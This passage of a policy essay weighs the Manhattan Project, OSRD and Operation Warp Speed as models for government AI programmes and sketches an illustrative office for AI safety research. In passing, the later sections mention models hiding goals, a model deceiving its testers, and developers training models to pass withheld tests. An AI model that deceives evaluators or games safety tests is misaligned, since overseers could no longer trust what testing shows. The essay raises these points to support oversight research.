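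The table also leaves out urgency, the state of the science and the location of the expertise, all of which Gross and Sampat discuss elsewhere. OSRD could choose from hundreds of firms and dozens of universities, but the United States now has thousands of capable firms and nearly 300 active research universities. Gross and Sampat's earlier paper, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021), describes crisis problems as urgent, high-stakes and often unanticipated. The dangers of AI don't fit "unanticipated" well, because people have been predicting them for years. This early warning is an advantage. Conant thought basic research should be done before a crisis, and for some AI risks there may still be time to do it.

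### What happened when the government tried again

The best recent test of wartime methods was the COVID-19 pandemic. The White House adviser Peter Navarro cited the Manhattan Project in a memorandum early in 2020, and the vaccine programme that followed, Operation Warp Speed, resembled the fission work in several ways. The government backed several vaccines in parallel, helped run the trials and paid companies to build up production before anyone knew which would work.

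Officials announced the programme in May 2020. It supported six main candidates, two for each of three kinds of vaccine. American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. They eventually authorised two more of the six, but never the other two. The first authorisation came seven months after the programme was announced, whereas several years had previously been a good result for a vaccine.

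Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit for this pace. Scientists had already worked on messenger RNA vaccines for decades and on other coronaviruses for years. Pfizer declined federal development money, but the government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. That promise reduced the company's commercial risk without directing its research.

Vaccinating people went less smoothly. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December. By then the government had distributed about 12.4 million doses, but clinics had given only about 2.8 million. States, hospitals and pharmacies had to carry out the vaccinations, and many were not ready. The pace picked up in the following weeks, but the early delay fits quite well with Mowery's argument that a programme with a specific product can still stall when many separate users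 have to adopt it.

Gross and Sampat argue that the government should also have had a central office for the pandemic's other problems, such as treatments, tests, epidemic models and safer ways to run schools and hospitals. The National Institutes of Health was slow to switch to COVID-19 research, partly because it usually waits for researchers to propose topics and partly because of paperwork. The argument is plausible, but Gross and Sampat do not estimate what such an office would have achieved, and they concede that political divisions might have hampered it.

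Fast Grants was a private attempt to fill part of that gap. The businessman Patrick Collison, the economist Tyler Cowen and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started it in April 2020. Scientists could apply in under half an hour, and the organisers promised a decision within 48 hours. They made more than 260 grants from a fund of over $50 million, an average of roughly $190,000 per grant. One grant helped Yale researchers develop SalivaDirect, a test that needed no nasal swab.

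When the organisers surveyed recipients, 64 percent said their work would not have happened without the grant. This is good evidence that competent scientists were waiting for money that ordinary funders could not deliver quickly. It is little help in judging whether quick decisions picked better projects, because grateful recipients may be biased and there was no comparison group.

### Six questions for three kinds of AI work

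The table below adapts Gross and Sampat's comparison for AI and adds the questions about expertise, urgency and science. Gross and Sampat do not apply it to AI themselves. The answers are judgements, and some will change as the technology does.

| | Building AGI | AI safety research | Defence against AI-enabled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal or many? | One in name, with no agreed test for reaching it | Many | Many |
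| One customer or many? | Many, with the government as one buyer among them | A few frontier AI developers and the officials who test their models | Nearly every organisation that uses computers |
| Who holds the expertise? | Mostly the developers | Developers, universities and independent institutes | Security firms, software makers, intelligence agencies and AI developers |
| How urgent is it? | It depends on how close a rival is | Very, if AI improves faster than people learn to control it | Very |
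| How much science is ready? | A lot, and the developers are adding to it | Little for the hardest problems | Much of it |
| Who must adopt the results? | Customers, many of them eager | The same few developers, perhaps reluctantly | Millions of owners of existing systems |
| Closest precedent | The Manhattan Project, without government ownership | OSRD | The COVID-19 response |

Building AGI resembles building the atomic bomb mainly in having a single named goal, although that goal is loosely defined. The larger difference is that companies are already trying to build AGI.

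They also have the money. OSRD spent $536 million in all, which Gross and Sampat put at over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Adjusting only for prices makes the wartime effort look small, though, because the whole economy was much smaller. OSRD's most expensive year was 1944–45, when it spent $167.5 million. That was about 0.07 percent of an annual GDP of roughly $225 billion. The Manhattan Project's peak was about 0.4 percent. Taking today's American GDP as roughly $32 trillion, the sums compare as follows:

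| | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| OSRD's average over five years, in 2022 prices | About $1.8 billion |
| OSRD's peak, as the same share of today's GDP | About $24 billion |
| The Manhattan Project's peak, as the same share of today's GDP | About $128 billion |
| American companies' commitments to AI infrastructure in 2025 | Over $400 billion |

The last figure, from Kratsios's report, is an imperfect match because it covers commitments rather than money already spent, and because some of the data centres will run ordinary services instead of training new models. Still, the companies committed about three times what a modern Manhattan Project would cost in its peak year, and they commit the equivalent of OSRD's entire wartime spending in little more than a week. A government that matched the Manhattan Project's peak would add about a third to an existing effort, whereas in 1942 nobody else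 in the United States was going to pay for the bomb.

### The best case for a state-led programme

The better arguments for putting the state in charge are about security and control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential one in 2024, summarised in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit on a few disks. If an AGI's weights were a decisive military asset, stealing them would be far cheaper for an adversary than building a rival model, so the government would have to guard them.

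The same applies to secret methods that make training more efficient. If a training run costs $10 billion with published methods and a secret method makes training four times as efficient, a country that steals the secret can do the same run for $2.5 billion. The commenter thinks this gives AI a choke point that electricity, aerospace and the internet lacked.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* acknowledges that calls for a Manhattan Project are usually a cliché, but makes an exception for AI because powerful systems could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons if nobody can be sure of controlling them. It proposes that the government bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. The government would also use their expertise to build its own highly secure data centres,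 cut off from outside networks. The plan responds to the developers' complaint that none of them can slow down alone.

Supporters disagree about how much the state should own. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the commission's version as a centralised effort in which the state leads and coordinates private companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls for public ownership, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

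The combined case is strong if a few companies are close to building something whose theft or misuse could be catastrophic. Private control would then be hard to defend, and there is a precedent for refusing it. From 1946 until the 1960s, American law allowed only the government to own the materials for making nuclear bombs.

Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution, especially in information and communications, eventually produces calls for central management or public ownership, and that the argument is always the same. This history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not settle whether AI is more like the telephone or plutonium, which is what the two sides disagree about.

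A more practical objection is that state control reduces some dangers but creates others. Government guards would make theft harder, though Soviet spies still got into the Manhattan Project. Bringing American companies together would end the race between them but might convince China that it was in a race with the United States. Public ownership would also concentrate a great deal of power in the president.

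### Gibbons and Tooze against the Manhattan framing

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) discusses a similar danger. Rebecca Gibbons writes that analysts have compared AI to more than fifty things, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, but that nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison. She believes this comparison is misdirecting policy. She thinks commentators have paid too little attention to three parts of it: who controls the technology, what safety means, and the talk of a new Manhattan Project.

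She finds the analogy partly useful on the question of control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Each carries an enormous responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with the present arrangement.

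Nuclear weapons and AI models cause harm in different ways. A nuclear missile can kill large numbers of people within half an hour of the launch order. Governments do not release nuclear weapons for the public to use and improve, as happens with a released AI model. The harm from the model comes later, when other people use it to develop biological weapons, attack infrastructure or manipulate markets.

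The Army kept control of its bombs after building them, so managing the project and managing the danger were nearly the same job. The same would be true of a state-led AI programme only if it kept its models to itself. If it released them, or if companies abroad released similar ones, it would face the same misuse as before nationalisation. Nationalisation would also leave the decision with one person, unless Congress required others to agree. Authority would move from a company's head to the president, whose nuclear authority already worries most Americans.

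Gibbons wants to give the US government space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, but a race to AGI would reduce both.

The economic historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison for a different reason. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people turn to historical parallels in uncertain times because the stories tend to end well. They talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima, and remember the nuclear arms race as something the West managed and won. In his view, such parallels comfort people and make them underestimate how new their situation is.

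Tooze sets out the economic difference in a *Financial Times* column that Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (Tooze, 2026). The Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy. AI grew out of search engines and advertising while research spending was moving from government to business. Technology companies first paid for it from their own cash, but as the race for AGI intensified, it became tied to Wall Street. The people who warn about its dangers also have huge commercial interests in it, so listeners immediately suspect them of wanting rules that protect their position.

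Tooze also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. This may be the most useful contrast for a government considering restraint. Roosevelt could have cancelled the bomb and left behind some unfinished factories, whereas a president who halted AI development now would hurt investors, pension funds and data centre builders, all of whom would probably object.

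His contrast is a little too sharp in places. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and notes that much of it went to private contractors who worked to keep the government alarmed. So commercial interests helped drive the nuclear arms race too, if not the first bomb. His complaint that the comparison is comforting also doesn't fit people like Belfield, who use the Manhattan Project as an example of a mistaken race.

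### What an imperfect comparison is good for

Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is worth keeping despite such large differences. In her review of 43 studies, she finds that nuclear history helps researchers in three ways that do not depend on AI being very similar to nuclear technology.

Nuclear history gives AI policy researchers concepts to adapt. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because rivals could sabotage its data centres. The history also helps researchers see which approaches will probably fail. Many have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and concluded that inspectors would struggle to track software that anyone can copy. Some have therefore looked at controlling chips instead, which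 are physical objects from a small number of suppliers. The serious proposals for international control in the 1940s also make it easier to discuss equally ambitious ones for AI.

Hatz's conclusion is sensible, but the way she chose studies made it more likely. She included only studies that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, and left out those that discussed the analogy without making recommendations. People who thought the comparison useless were unlikely to write a study that met her criteria. Her review is therefore good evidence that the comparison can help, but it reveals little about how often it does. She also reports that several of the researchers she reviewed acknowledge that nuclear weapons are a single case, which nobody can rerun with different choices.

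Her point about failures applies equally to OSRD. By identifying which of its features would not work for AI, a government can learn what it would have to replace.

### Where OSRD fits better

AI safety research covers several problems, and progress on one would not guarantee progress on another. Researchers need ways to find out whether a model has hidden goals, supervise large numbers of AI agents, contain models during testing and measure dangerous abilities before release. Like OSRD's work, this research is a portfolio of projects. A safety programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with a single product to aim for, would have to guess which problem mattered most.

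Safety research is also easier to put into use than OSRD's work was, because a handful of developers could build a new method into the most capable models. But the science is much less ready than radar was. Fission in 1940 is a closer match, because Bush's office had to pay for basic research before anyone could say whether a weapon was possible.

Public funding for safety research also makes good economic sense. Suppose a new method for detecting deception costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. The method would be worth $20 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone, especially if rivals could copy the result. Developers also fund safety research for other reasons, such as reputation and concern about safety, so the funding shortfall is smaller than this invented example implies. It is probably largest for work that helps everyone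 but gives no developer an advantage.

Defence against AI-enabled attacks is different because much of it involves getting people to use protections that already exist. For example, the cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found to be weak already has replacements, but every organisation with older systems still has to switch.

A hospital might have a records system that will last another five years. Replacing it now costs $2 million and cuts the yearly chance of a successful attack from 4 percent to 1 percent. If an attack costs the hospital $10 million, the upgrade saves it an average of $300,000 a year, or $1.5 million over five years. That is less than the upgrade costs, so the hospital waits. But an attack might also cost patients and neighbouring hospitals $5 million. Including those losses, the upgrade saves $2.25 million, which is more than it costs. A subsidy of a little over $500,000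 would be enough to persuade the hospital to upgrade now.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a research office would leave much of the problem unsolved. A modern office could send experts to hospitals, as OSRD sent scientists to the front, but it would need to reach far more people than Bush did, and many of them would need money more than advice. The doses left unused after Operation Warp Speed are a closer warning of this problem than OSRD's experience.

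### An illustration: an office for AI safety research

Of the three tasks, safety research looks most like OSRD's work. The office sketched here illustrates how far the similarity extends. Its numbers are assumptions, and a real office would need much more thought.

| | OSRD | Illustrative office | Does the wartime feature carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets problems | Specialists working with officers | Specialists working with government testers and developers' safety staff | Yes, if developers report their failures |
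| Who holds contracts | Universities and companies, mostly by invitation | Universities, independent institutes and companies, partly by open application | Yes |
| Equipment | Contractors had it or could obtain it with OSRD's help | Rented computing, plus access to developers' models | Mostly not |
| Who owns results | The government or the contractor | The contractor, with a free licence for any developer to use the results for safety | Partly |
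| Who oversees it | The president, and Congress through the budget | The same, with an independent board and published contracts | Partly |
| Who uses results | The armed services | Developers | Only if somebody can require it |

Work on each problem would start in a small section, as it did at the NDRC. An officer whose radio kept failing had good reason to tell Bush's staff, but a developer might prefer not to disclose that its model had deceived its testers. As a partial remedy, developers could report failures to the office in confidence, as drug companies did with compounds in the malaria programme, and the office could tell other researchers what had gone wrong without naming the company.

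The office would invite laboratories with the right skills to take on some contracts. But AI safety is a young field, and the sections would not know everyone worth funding, so perhaps half the money should go to open applications, as at the CMR. The office could add small grants decided within days, modelled on Fast Grants. For practical tools, it could also copy the government's deal with Pfizer and promise to buy anything that passed a published test, letting bidders choose their own methods.

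With OSRD's average budget of $1.8 billion a year, the office could buy enough computing power to study existing models in depth, but not enough to train its own to compete with the best. If it spent half the budget on computing, at an assumed $2.50 an hour for each advanced chip, the $900 million would buy 360 million hours, or about 41,000 chips running all year. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 58 megawatts. CSIS reports that xAI is building gigawatt-scale power for its data centres around Memphis, roughly seventeen times as much.

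The office would depend on developers for access to their models. Researchers can test a model's behaviour by sending it questions through an ordinary interface. To look for hidden goals, they also need to see the calculations inside it, and sometimes to retrain it and watch what changes. Developers will worry that outsiders could leak the weights. Researchers could work on the developer's own secure machines, but the company could then see the tests and train its next model to pass them, so the office would have to withhold some tests.

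The wartime model fails most clearly on access to AI systems. Bush could offer universities money and equipment they did not have, but an equivalent office for AI would be asking some of the richest companies in the world for access as a favour. The government's voluntary framework provides a month of early access, which would be too short for many studies. Longer access would probably require a law or a condition in the government's contracts to buy AI.

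Ownership is easier to settle than publication, because safety methods are most useful when everyone uses them. The office could ask for a broader free licence than the NDRC got. Any developer could use the method for safety, and the inventor would keep other commercial rights. Publishing a technique that reveals how a model hides its goals might help somebody train a model to hide them better. Outside reviewers could delay such papers, but only for a fixed time, so that the work does not stay secret permanently.

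Bush's direct access to Roosevelt protected OSRD from rival departments, and a new AI office would benefit from similar access. But it would need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than Bush's committee had, because many of the best AI researchers own shares in the companies the office would study. These researchers could give technical advice, but people without such shares should choose the contracts and publish their reasons.

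OSRD also had a natural end. Gross and Sampat think temporary programmes attract money and allies more easily, and Japan's surrender made it clear that this one was over. No similar event would show Congress that AI was safe. An AI office could close after five years unless Congress voted to renew it, but the date would be arbitrary, and researchers might leave as it approached.

The hardest part would be getting developers to use the office's findings. The office could post researchers at AI companies, as the Rad Lab posted scientists at air bases. But those scientists and the officers they worked with both wanted to win the war, whereas a developer that adopts a costly safety measure may lose customers to one that does not. Better research would not remove that pressure, but a regulator could by requiring every developer to adopt the measure.
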